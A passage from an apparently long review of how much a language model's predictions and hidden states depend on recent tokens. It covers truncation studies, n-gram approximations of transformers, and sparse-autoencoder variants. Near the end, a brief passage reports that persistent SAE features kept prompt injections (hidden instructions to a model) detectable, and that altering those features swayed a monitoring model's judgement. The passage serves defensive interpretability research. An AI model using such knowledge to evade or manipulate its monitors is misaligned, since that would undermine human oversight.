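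When the difference between two predictions is small, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to its square. Halving the difference therefore divides the divergence by about four, so the divergence falls with roughly twice the exponent of the difference. The share of positions where the most likely token changed fell much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.37 to 0.42. Doubling the window halves the extra loss but reduces the number of changed top tokens by only about a quarter.

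### A few tokens get most of the benefit

The average loss also doesn't show how unevenly the benefit of long context is spread across tokens. If truncation raises the average loss by 0.1 nats, every token might have become about 10% less probable. It might also be that 95% of tokens are unaffected and the other 5% each lose 2 nats of log-probability, which makes them about seven times less probable. Perplexity is the same in both cases.

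Researchers have suspected the second pattern for some time. Vakilian and colleagues cite two studies that predate Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) found that predictions are most sensitive to the most recent text. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) reported that only a small fraction of tokens benefit from context beyond the nearest couple of thousand tokens.

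Fang and colleagues argue in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (2025) that an average over all tokens is a poor test of long-context ability. They pick out the tokens that need long context by comparing the log-probability of the actual next token given the long input and given the short one. In their version, Vakilian and colleagues count a position as long-context if the next token has a probability of at least 0.37 given the whole text, and if that is at least 7.4 times its probability given only the last 32 tokens.

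Vakilian and colleagues applied this criterion to 5,000 positions in government reports, using Mistral 7B Instruct and contexts of 100 to 1,000 tokens. They tested whether a large Jensen-Shannon distance could detect the long-context positions. They don't state how many positions met the criterion, but the detector's precision and error rates imply that about 5% did. Each of these tokens loses at least 2 in log-probability with only 32 tokens of context, so they alone would add about 0.1 to the average loss, or 10% to perplexity.

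The same figures show that the loss on the actual next token can miss large changes in the prediction. The Jensen-Shannon distance was above 0.55, a large change, at about 15% of positions. At seven in ten of these, the next token did not meet the long-context criterion, because the earlier text had not made it much more likely.

The benefit of a longer context can come from a few distant words. Cífka and Liutkus describe a passage in which an owl swoops through a dining-room window and a man later explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". The loss on "birds" drops sharply when the window grows to include the words about the owl, while most of the tokens in between make little difference. Across their documents, adding a single token rarely made a large difference, especially when the token was far back in the text.

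Retrieval is an extreme case of a task that needs long context. Kim hid a number in a passage of up to 4,096 tokens and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat it. With the whole text, accuracy was at least 98% at every length. With a sliding window, accuracy was close to zero until the window reached the number. A 512-token window was enough for 512-token passages but not for passages of 2,048 tokens or more. Yet at that window size, the smaller Qwen model's perplexity on ordinary text had almost fully recovered.

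Vakilian and colleagues suspect that training on text in which most tokens need little context biases models towards local continuations, even when the whole text is available. To test this, they looked for positions where the 32-token and full-context predictions differed, then boosted the tokens that the full context had made more likely. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, this raised Llama 3 8B's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) from 24.0 to 32.0 and Qwen2 7B's from 33.6 to 38.5.

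The gains are consistent with a local bias, but boosting likely tokens also makes the output less random, which can by itself improve short factual answers. Comparing the results with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature, which also reduces randomness, would help separate the two effects.

### Predictions from fewer than ten tokens

Most of these results are for windows of 32 tokens or more, while the hidden-state experiments used one to ten. The few results for windows that short suggest that the prediction is usually very different from the full-context one. In Cífka and Liutkus's experiment, most of the reduction in loss came at context lengths of 8 tokens or more, so a model given three tokens misses most of it.

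Vakilian and colleagues repeated their detection test with a short context of 8 tokens. Nearly 20% of the positions that did not count as long-context still had a Jensen-Shannon distance above the detection threshold, compared with about 11% in the test with 32 tokens. Many predictions that seem unaffected by the cut to 8 tokens when judged by the actual next token have therefore changed considerably.

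Kim's experiment with the first four tokens and a window of recent ones provides the closest match to a truncated context with n = 4. The first four tokens of a thousand-token passage probably contribute little information, but attention heads can put spare weight on them, much as they do on BOS. The table gives the median KL divergence from the full-context prediction for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Tokens kept | Recent tokens among them | Books | Python |
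|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 508 | 0.040 | 0.14 |

Half of the book passages had a KL divergence of at least 3.0. If the model were certain of a token given the whole text, a divergence of 3.0 would mean that the short context gave that token a probability of only 5%. A second comparison by Kim reports values of about 0.011 for books and 0.003 for Python at 512 tokens, so the exact divergences are uncertain. But even an error of that size would not make the prediction from four recent tokens a close match.

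Kim did not measure hidden states, and Dooms and Wilhelm used a different model, so the geometric and functional errors come from different networks. Both results are consistent with Dooms and Wilhelm's warning about loss and accuracy. For n = 3 or 4, the best available evidence suggests that the typical prediction changes a great deal, not only the prediction at an occasional name or password.

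## How far do n-gram counts reproduce a transformer's predictions?

All the truncation experiments above ran the transformer itself, so they kept its ability to generalise. Matching its predictions with n-gram counts is harder, mainly because most possible contexts never occur in any corpus.

### Contexts that the corpus doesn't contain

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ trigrams. A corpus of 360 billion tokens contains at most 360 billion different ones, or less than 0.3% of the total. The table gives all the others a count of zero. Most of these are nonsense, but many are ordinary phrases that don't appear in the corpus.

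A network can treat a new phrase like similar phrases from its training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tests this with adjective order, such as the preference for "big red" over "red big". Bigram counts of the two adjectives are enough to pick the right order for 90.3% of the test items. These counts give no basis for choosing when a pair has not yet appeared in training in either order, but two language models still preferred the right order for such pairs up to about 85% of the time.

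A transformer can need far fewer training examples than there are possible sequences. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* uses artificial languages in which short phrases combine into longer ones. One of them allows about ten trillion different sequences of 16 tokens. The paper's formula implies that a transformer needs on the order of ten million examples to learn the phrase structure, which is enough to predict the last token from the other 15.

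Count-based models handle missing counts by backing off to shorter contexts and, as a last resort, to each token's overall frequency. Backoff has two main versions. In the first, the model shortens the context only if that context never occurs. If "bearded locksmith" occurs once, before "who", then "who" gets a probability of 1 and every other token gets 0. In the second, the model also shortens the context for individual next tokens. If "said" never follows "bearded locksmith", its score depends on how often it follows "locksmith", usually multiplied by a penalty such as 0.4. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) points out that these scores are not valid probabilities without a further correction. In both versions, a longer match uses more of the preceding text but usually rests on fewer examples.

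### Choosing among hundreds of rules

Nguyen made the first broad attempt to describe a transformer's individual predictions with counts, using more flexible rules than backoff. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and does one of three things with each:

- It keeps the token, so the token has to appear in the matching text.
- It drops the token and closes the gap.
- It averages over the token, so any token can appear in that place.

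With seven tokens, there are several hundred distinct rules. The table below shows three of them for the context "the tired dog", with invented counts and only three possible next words.

| Prediction | Matches in the corpus | "slept" | "barked" | "ran" | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three tokens: "the tired dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drop "tired": "the dog" | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
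| Average over "tired": "the [any token] dog" | 200 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Transformer | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |

For the third rule, 80 of the 200 matches continue with "slept", so the rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.4. The last column is the total variation distance, which for this rule is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.1. This is the smallest distance, so the third rule best describes the transformer's prediction. Its most likely word is "slept", the same as the transformer's.

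If the transformer had instead given the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the second rule would have fitted perfectly, and this would also have counted as agreement. The procedure uses the transformer's prediction to choose the rule, so Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation. His agreement figures therefore do not measure the accuracy of a fixed n-gram model that could replace the transformer.

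He trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the most likely token under the best rule matched the transformer's on new text, along with the result for a fixed rule, the first version of backoff.

| Tokens of context allowed | TinyStories, best rule | TinyStories, backoff | Wikipedia, best rule | Wikipedia, backoff |
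|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 43.7% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 43.9% |

When Nguyen chose the rule by the largest difference in any single token's probability instead of by the total variation distance, agreement with seven tokens of context rose to 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. He reports these figures in his summary.

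With seven tokens, choosing the rule for each prediction adds more than 20 percentage points to the agreement. On Wikipedia, backoff hardly improves beyond three tokens, probably because the longer matches are based on too few examples. The best rule keeps improving, but perhaps partly because there are more rules to choose from than the two available with one token.

Nguyen recognises this problem. A set with one rule per vocabulary entry, each giving its own token a probability of 1, would always contain a rule that agreed with the transformer's top choice, but those rules would be far from most of the transformer's distributions. The average distance of his best rules fell from 0.74 with one token to 0.27 with seven on TinyStories, and from 0.77 to 0.39 on Wikipedia, so the closer fit is not just an effect of counting top choices. Even with seven tokens, an average of 39% of the probability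 on Wikipedia would have to move to different tokens to match the transformer. Repeating the test with equally many rules from unrelated contexts would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

The TinyStories transformer's top choice was the actual next token 69.6% of the time. The best rule agrees with the transformer more often than that, so the rules must also reproduce some of its errors. In one story, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb", but both the transformer and the best rule predict "play". The rule matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". When the story soon continues with "She climbed", the best rule correctly predicts "climbed", while the transformer predicts "would".

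### Which predictions do the rules describe well?

Knowing in advance which predictions the rules can describe would be a step towards an explanation. Nguyen trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same stories in different orders, then compared their predictions for about 6,000 contexts of seven tokens. For this test he used only rules that keep an unbroken run of the most recent tokens.

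As expected, predictions for common contexts were closer to the counts for all seven tokens, but how closely they matched varied widely among rarer contexts. For contexts that occurred only once, predictions ranged from a close match to almost no overlap with the counts.

Agreement between the five copies was a better guide to whether a rule could describe their predictions. When the copies made similar predictions, at least one rule was usually close, even if the context was rare. This rule often used only some of the seven tokens, so the transformers were in effect backing off. If the copies disagree, no single rule can be close to them all. Checking for agreement therefore shows which predictions a rule can describe, but not which rule describes them, and it requires training several models.

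Nguyen also compared a transformer's predictions from a single token with bigram counts, for each of the 22,800 distinct tokens in TinyStories. The predictions of a transformer trained to attend only to the current token were much closer to the counts than those of an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer rarely has to predict from a single token during training, so it must learn the bigram probabilities from longer contexts. Truncated inputs and count tables can therefore give different predictions even when n = 1 and the table has few gaps.

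### One formula for every word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict a model's log-probabilities with a single formula instead of choosing a rule for each prediction:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w)\approx a+b_1\log p_1(w)+b_2\log p_5(w)+b_3\,s(w)$$

Here p₁ is the frequency of word w in a corpus, and p₅ is its 5-gram probability given the previous four words, with backoff. The last term, s, measures how similar the word is in meaning to the preceding words, using the cosine similarity between a fixed vector for the word and the average of the vectors for those preceding words.

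They applied this formula to 1,418 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. The models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and include transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern type of recurrent network). The researchers fitted the constant and the three weights separately for each checkpoint but used the same values for every word.

At its best fit, the formula accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. This best fit came early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence on the predictions, so the model with the 98% fit had learned little more than which words are common.

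The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, where it still stayed above 50%. By then, these models were doing better than smaller ones on standard tests, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that their predictions reflect more complex information.

A formula that accounts for half the variance in log-probabilities can still be far off for individual words. Its typical error is about 71% of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 4 bits, the typical error would be 2.8 bits, or a factor of about seven in probability.

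The test also favours short contexts. The model predicts one word in each sentence from only the earlier words of that sentence, so it has no distant text to use. The test also leaves out sentences with capital letters after the first word, which removes most names. Names were the words that kept benefiting from longer contexts in Cífka and Liutkus's experiment, so the fit would probably be worse for words deep in an ordinary document.

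A high correlation between a model's predictions and n-gram probabilities doesn't show that the model computes those probabilities, because two good predictors of the same language will correlate anyway. For example, "hand" often comes after "on the other" in a corpus, and any good model of English should give it a high probability there, whether it counts phrases or uses grammar and meaning.

The fit hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on. This is consistent with the model and the counts both reflecting general patterns in English, but the test is weak because large corpora have similar n-gram counts. The n-gram neurons and bigram subnetworks discussed above are better evidence that transformers do some n-gram computation, because they were found inside the network.

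### Short n-grams first

The early peak is part of a regular sequence. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of GPT-2's smallest size and saved 222 checkpoints of each. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models generally wrote coherent sentences by step 10,000.

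The models' predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens of training. They were later most similar to those of bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared whole distributions and found the same pattern for unigrams and bigrams. The average KL divergence from each of these two distributions reached a minimum and then rose, so the models' predictions became less similar to short n-gram predictions after the models had learned them.

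Michaelov and colleagues found this order in Mamba and RWKV as well as in transformers, so it doesn't depend on attention. Larger models' predictions moved further from those of short n-grams, but small and large models ended up about equally correlated with longer n-grams. Word frequency still had some influence late in training, when models gave common words more probability than 5-gram counts alone would predict.

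During training of Nguyen's TinyStories model, the distance between its predictions and the best rule using four or fewer tokens eventually began to rise, while the distance to the best rule using six or seven was still falling. He also trained a larger model on the stories long enough that it began to memorise them. Its loss when given only the last few tokens then rose, even on stories from its training data. He suggests that the model was using capacity to memorise long contexts at the expense of short ones.

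Early in training, a transformer's predictions may depend more on which words are nearby than on their order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared a small GPT-2 with networks that ignored word order and with n-gram models, which use it. The GPT-2 correlated better with the networks at first and with the n-gram models later.

A network can also pass through these stages without storing n-grams. In the artificial languages of *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, a transformer's loss fell in steps, levelling off each time near the lowest loss possible with a certain length of context. After each step, the researchers replaced part of the context and measured the change in the last layer's hidden states. Replacing a phrase with another of the same type soon had almost no effect, while changing the type had a large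 effect. The network had matched the loss of an n-gram model by tracking types of phrase instead of exact tokens.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia models on text generated by n-gram models. After step 8,000 of training, Pythia 12B predicted bigram-generated text better as the context contained more of it. A model that always predicted like a bigram table would gain nothing from the extra context, so Pythia must have been adapting to the unusual text.

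### Counts with no limit on n

A count-based model can also use far longer matches than five or eight tokens. Liu and colleagues built one that finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs in the corpus, then counts which tokens follow it there. To avoid storing a table for every n, it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text starting at that position. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the model can find and count them quickly.

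The main tests used 360 billion tokens from the Pile, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. The model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The median n was 7, which means six tokens of context. When n was at least 16, the model was right more than 75% of the time.

For more than half of the tokens, the matching text had only one continuation in the corpus, and 75% of these continuations were correct. The model was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was worse at predicting the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact.

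These figures measure accuracy on human text, not agreement with a transformer. Liu and colleagues also grouped the tokens by the probability Llama 2 gave them. The unlimited n-gram model was usually more accurate when that probability was high. But even when it was very low, the n-gram model was right more than 20% of the time, or 50% when the corpus had only one continuation, so the two models fail on partly different tokens.

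A weighted average of the unlimited n-gram model's and the transformer's predictions was better than the transformer's alone. With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens, it reduced the perplexity of Llama 2 70B on the Pile's test set from 4.65 to 3.95. Counts from the Pile reduced the perplexity of GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, from 6.51 to 5.85, so GPT-J had not learned everything that the counts from its own training data could provide. Some of the gain may come from passages that recur almost word for word, such as licences and quotations. In preliminary tests of open-ended writing, however, the unlimited n-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the combined model go off topic.

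## What does this mean for sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a few directions, called features. Its dictionary usually contains many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If the last few tokens account for much of a hidden state, many of these labels will refer to a word or short phrase, even if the model is also doing something more complex.

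### Why common tokens get their own features

For a hidden state a, a standard SAE computes a list of feature activations f and a reconstruction â:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the average squared distance between a and â, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. A missing component of a given length adds the same amount to the squared error whether or not it determines the next token.

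A feature that can account for a component of squared length s, occurring in a fraction p of the training states, reduces the average squared error by up to ps. If "of" makes up 2% of all tokens and its component has a squared length of 9, a feature for "of" reduces the error by up to 0.18. For a component of the same size that occurs once in a million tokens, the maximum reduction is 0.000009, which is 20,000 times smaller. Training would therefore favour the feature for "of", even if the rare component is the one that encodes "heron" in the password sentence.

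Dooms and Wilhelm call this a training imbalance. Each training text gives the SAE the state for BOS and the first token, then for BOS and the first two tokens, and so on. They say the SAE may receive the states of about 2,000 common n-grams more than a million times as often as that of an arbitrary n-gram.

Exact repeats of these states occur mostly at the beginning of texts, but the first three positions provide only about 1% of the states in a 256-token training text. The imbalance can therefore have a large effect only if later states also resemble the states that their last few tokens would produce alone, so it matters how close the approximation is.

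Dooms and Wilhelm found signs of the imbalance in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. The more common a token was in OpenWebText, the more accurately the SAE reconstructed its single-token state and the fewer features it used. The effect was weaker for common bigrams.

### How many features respond to a single token?

Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the features at layer 8 of RES-JB could be activated by at least one token placed alone after BOS. For 39% of these features, the same token produced the strongest activation both alone and in longer texts, and for 66% at least one token matched. So a feature's response to single tokens often predicts its behaviour in real text.

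They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams, so the two groups must overlap. They inspected the first 21 features by hand and judged more than half uninteresting, including those for "told", "With" and "Pier". A minority of the layer's features responded to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

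The share also depends on dictionary size. A small SAE has too few features to give individual tokens their own, a medium one has features for groups of tokens, and a large one has features for specific tokens.

To measure how much context a feature needs, Dooms and Wilhelm look for the shortest suffix that activates it:

1. Find the text and position where the feature's activation is highest. Leave out features that never exceed 10, which may be dead (almost never active) or may respond only by chance.
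2. Run the model on the last token up to that position, then the last two, the last three, and so on.
3. Record the first n at which the activation is positive, and the first n at which it reaches 90% of its maximum.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 at the final "is" of the password sentence. Its activation is 0 for "is" alone, 3 for "password is" and 18.5 for "the password is". The shortest suffix is then two tokens by the first criterion and three by the second.

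In GPT-2 small, very short suffixes were enough to activate every tested feature at layer 5, but some features at layer 10 needed longer ones. This fits the finding that truncating the context changes hidden states less in early layers.

The test uses only one text per feature, so it can miss other contexts that activate the same feature. A feature that depends on position in the text can also seem to need a long context when it doesn't. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge this second problem and call current measures of complexity inexact.

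### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Researchers can easily label a feature as detecting something abstract when it only responds to a short phrase. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text.

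Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens or phrases into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. They tried several ways of inserting the text and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes the shares higher than any single method would.

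For 248 features that did not respond to the inserted words, Ma and colleagues had another language model try to write texts without reasoning that activated each feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed this test. The test is strict, since a feature that responds to both reasoning and a particular phrase would also fail. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features.

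They also show that sparsity can favour simple cues even when frequency has no effect. Suppose every reasoning state contains a cue such as "wait", of length 1 in a single direction, plus a varied component, also of length about 1, spread over 100 other directions, so that each of those has a typical coefficient of 0.1. With a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, the best solution shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue's coefficient falls to 0.7, but less than 0.3% of the varied component's squared length remains.

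This happens even when the dictionary contains all the right directions. The setup is a simplified model of one step of an SAE, but it shows how training could preserve a word that usually accompanies reasoning and lose most of the rest.

### Giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm's solution, the Tokenized SAE, looks up the current token t in a table of vectors, one per vocabulary entry, and adds that token's vector to the reconstruction:

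$$\hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The encoder stays the same, so computing the features doesn't require the table.

Training starts with each token's vector in the table set to half its single-token state, which is the hidden state at that token when the input is just BOS followed by the token. Putting BOS first keeps the massive activations that occur at the first position out of the table. Each vector changes only when its own token occurs, so the table needs a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE.

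By the end of training, the table vectors contained about 0.5 to 0.6 of the original single-token state in GPT-2 small and about 0.4 to 0.45 in Pythia 1.4B. These figures are consistent with a moderate resemblance between the single-token and full-context states. If the two states had equal length and a centred cosine of 0.5, the multiple of the single-token state that best approximated the full-context state would be about 0.5. But the figures don't measure the resemblance directly, because the features also contribute and, as Dooms and Wilhelm report, the final proportion depends on its starting value.

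At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across the tested layers, they reached the ordinary SAE's final quality six to ten times faster. The table below shows the added cross-entropy in Pythia 1.4B when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state. Both SAEs keep only the 50 strongest features for each hidden state.

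| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The table of token vectors therefore improves the predictions as well as the squared error, though it doesn't have to provide the distant context by itself. The relative improvement shrinks with depth, while the absolute one stays at about 0.03. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the differences might change with more training.

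In GPT-2, the table also adds 50,257 vectors to an SAE with 12,288 features, which could make the comparison unfair. One commenter on the companion post proposed adding up the Tokenized SAE's features and table vectors, and giving an ordinary SAE about that many features. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a Tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features had already beaten an ordinary one with about 49,000. This is close to a fair test, but the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped at 130 million tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that a full-length comparison would be fair, but had not yet run one.

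Even if a larger ordinary SAE performed as well, the table would still have an advantage because researchers already know what activates each of its vectors. If a later part of the network reads only from one of these directions, it is using the identity of the current token. But similar tokens have similar vectors, so that part might be responding to numbers in general and not just to "9".

The same commenter suggested also subtracting the token's vector before the encoder. Dooms and Wilhelm had tried a related change, which was to remove single-token directions from the encoder. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally responds to each of the three words in the right context, but after this change it tended not to. A feature can detect both a token and its context, so separating the two completely can make the feature harder to interpret.

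Tokenized SAEs can also have more dead features than ordinary SAEs. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that 10% to 50% of a tokenized SAE's features were dead. This ranged from about the same number as in an ordinary SAE to twice as many. They expect fixing this to speed up training and improve reconstruction.

### Are the remaining features more interesting?

The features of a Tokenized SAE are much less similar to single-token states, and more of them need a suffix of at least three tokens. To see whether this also made them more meaningful, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from. They scored complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no clear pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

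| SAE at layer 8 | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with token table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with token table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The table of token vectors raised complexity for both types of SAE. But RES-JB scored almost as high without one, so other training choices may matter nearly as much. The samples are also small, and Dooms and Wilhelm recommend caution.

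Many of the new features are still local. The first 25 in one Tokenized SAE include features for bigrams such as "shown that", for the second piece of a word, and for a number followed by "feet" or "meters". Another is active only if the current token has already occurred in the text. A table of single tokens removes only the n = 1 part of the approximation, and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest adding longer n-grams.

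### Are token features an artefact?

A feature that responds to one token may be uninteresting but still describe the model correctly. The current token remains recognisable deep into the network, and OPT has feed-forward neurons that detect individual tokens. So even if the training imbalance explains why an SAE has so many token features, those features may still be accurate.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) looked for features that respond to one token and its variants among 3.5 million SAE features from five models. It found that they are concentrated in layer 0 and become much rarer in larger models. A longer analysis followed in July 2026. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million features from six models. They require a single-token feature to meet three conditions:

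- Its second-highest activation is at most 70% of its highest.
- At least 60% of its 20 strongest activations are for the same word, ignoring capital letters.
- That word is a complete one and not a fragment.

A feature that responds equally to "title" and "Title" would fail the first condition, although it detects only one word.

By this definition, the SAEs for GPT-2 small have only 364 single-token features across all 12 layers. Of these, 331 are in layer 0 and one is in layer 8. Dooms and Wilhelm, however, estimated that 35% to 45% of layer 8 features reconstruct common unigrams. Both analyses use SAEs from the RES-JB family, so the difference must come largely from the definitions. Changing the definition only to allow word fragments raises the total from 364 to 4,227.

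The concentration in layer 0 is also less surprising because these SAEs take the hidden state before each layer as input. At layer 0, a feature has little to represent except the token.

Cho, Wu and colleagues used a different method to count single-token features in Gemma 2 2B. They compared each feature's direction with the token embeddings and selected only features in the top 1% of their layer for how clearly one token stands out. That limits each layer to about 164 features, and most of the reported counts are between 100 and 157. Single-token features therefore seem to be spread evenly across layers, but this may be mainly a result of the method.

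The total number of single-token features equals 1.48% of one layer's dictionary in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. This supports the objection that token features matter less in larger models. The larger models' SAEs are smaller relative to their hidden states, which could explain part of the drop. But the share was 0.8% even for a GPT-2 SAE with four features per hidden dimension, so relative size is unlikely to explain all of it. The trend is tentative because it is based on only three models.

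Very common words are less likely to have a single-token feature than their frequency would suggest. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the 1,000 most frequent tokens account for 5.7% of single-token features but 20.4% of the others. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 account for 66.5%. In deeper layers, the states of common words are also among those that change most with context, so an SAE may need several features for "the" in different kinds of text.

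Cho, Wu and colleagues tested whether models use these features by subtracting one feature at a time from the hidden state and letting the later layers run as usual. In 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE, this lowered the score of the feature's own token significantly more than removing a comparable feature did. Removing a feature in a late layer had a much larger effect on the output, while removing one in an early layer disrupted the layers after it more.

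These features therefore affect the model's computation. However, the test measures the score for repeating the token that has just occurred, so it doesn't show how much the features help to predict the actual next token.

The results also depend on how researchers trained the SAE. When they removed a feature from one family of SAEs for Llama models, the token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its original value 96% to 98% of the time, so other components still identified the token. With the main family of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the rank stayed within that range only 62% to 71% of the time. A feature's importance in one SAE therefore doesn't reliably predict its importance in another.

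### Separating lasting context from new information

Tokenized SAEs remove what the current token can explain. Other methods look for information that persists from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for such information. For each pair of adjacent tokens, training encourages these features to have similar activations, and to differ from those of other texts in the same batch:

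$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp s(z_t,z_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t,z^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}$$

Here z_t is the list of reserved activations at token t, s is cosine similarity, and j runs over all the texts in the batch. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction. Without the other texts, the features could satisfy the requirement by never changing.

On exam questions, the reserved features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech. An ordinary type of SAE mainly grouped them by part of speech. Reconstruction quality was similar, so the hidden states must contain topic information that ordinary SAEs don't represent clearly.

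Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, use the same name, Temporal SAE, for a different method. An attention module first predicts as much of the current hidden state as it can from the earlier ones. A sparse set of features then represents what is left:

$$\hat a_t=D\,z_t^{\text{predicted}}+D\,z_t^{\text{new}}$$

On web text, the predicted part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66%. The predicted part's large share of the length may therefore not contradict the idea that the last few tokens determine most of the hidden state. A component that all hidden states share would be easy to predict and would add length without explaining any variance, so the gap between length and variance may resemble the gap between raw and mean-centred cosine. Earlier states can also help predict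 the current one simply because a text repeats words and grammatical patterns.

Lubana and colleagues also separated the slowly changing part of the hidden states from the rapidly changing part. The predicted features had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part. Features from three kinds of ordinary SAE had similarities of 0.35–0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. When the researchers grouped the tokens of a story, the predicted features separated its events, while ordinary SAE features mostly grouped occurrences of the same word.

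Both methods decide in advance which part of the SAE should carry context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let training choose how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a state h that combines its previous value with its new activation a:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

An activation's effect halves with every token if λ is 0.5, and about every 69 tokens if λ is 0.99. Training gave most features a small λ, and they behaved like ordinary local detectors, while the effects of a few lasted much longer. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that longer-range information occupies relatively few directions.

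The slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features that Luo and colleagues had selected using subject labels. In a test of prompt injection, where a text contains hidden instructions for the model, slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts. Changing them also affected the judgement of a model monitoring for such attacks.

Luo and colleagues also checked that ordinary SAE features persist because of the whole document, not just the current sentence. After a feature became active, the hidden state stayed aligned with its direction for longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Ordinary SAEs can therefore contain directions for lasting context, even though they process each hidden state separately.
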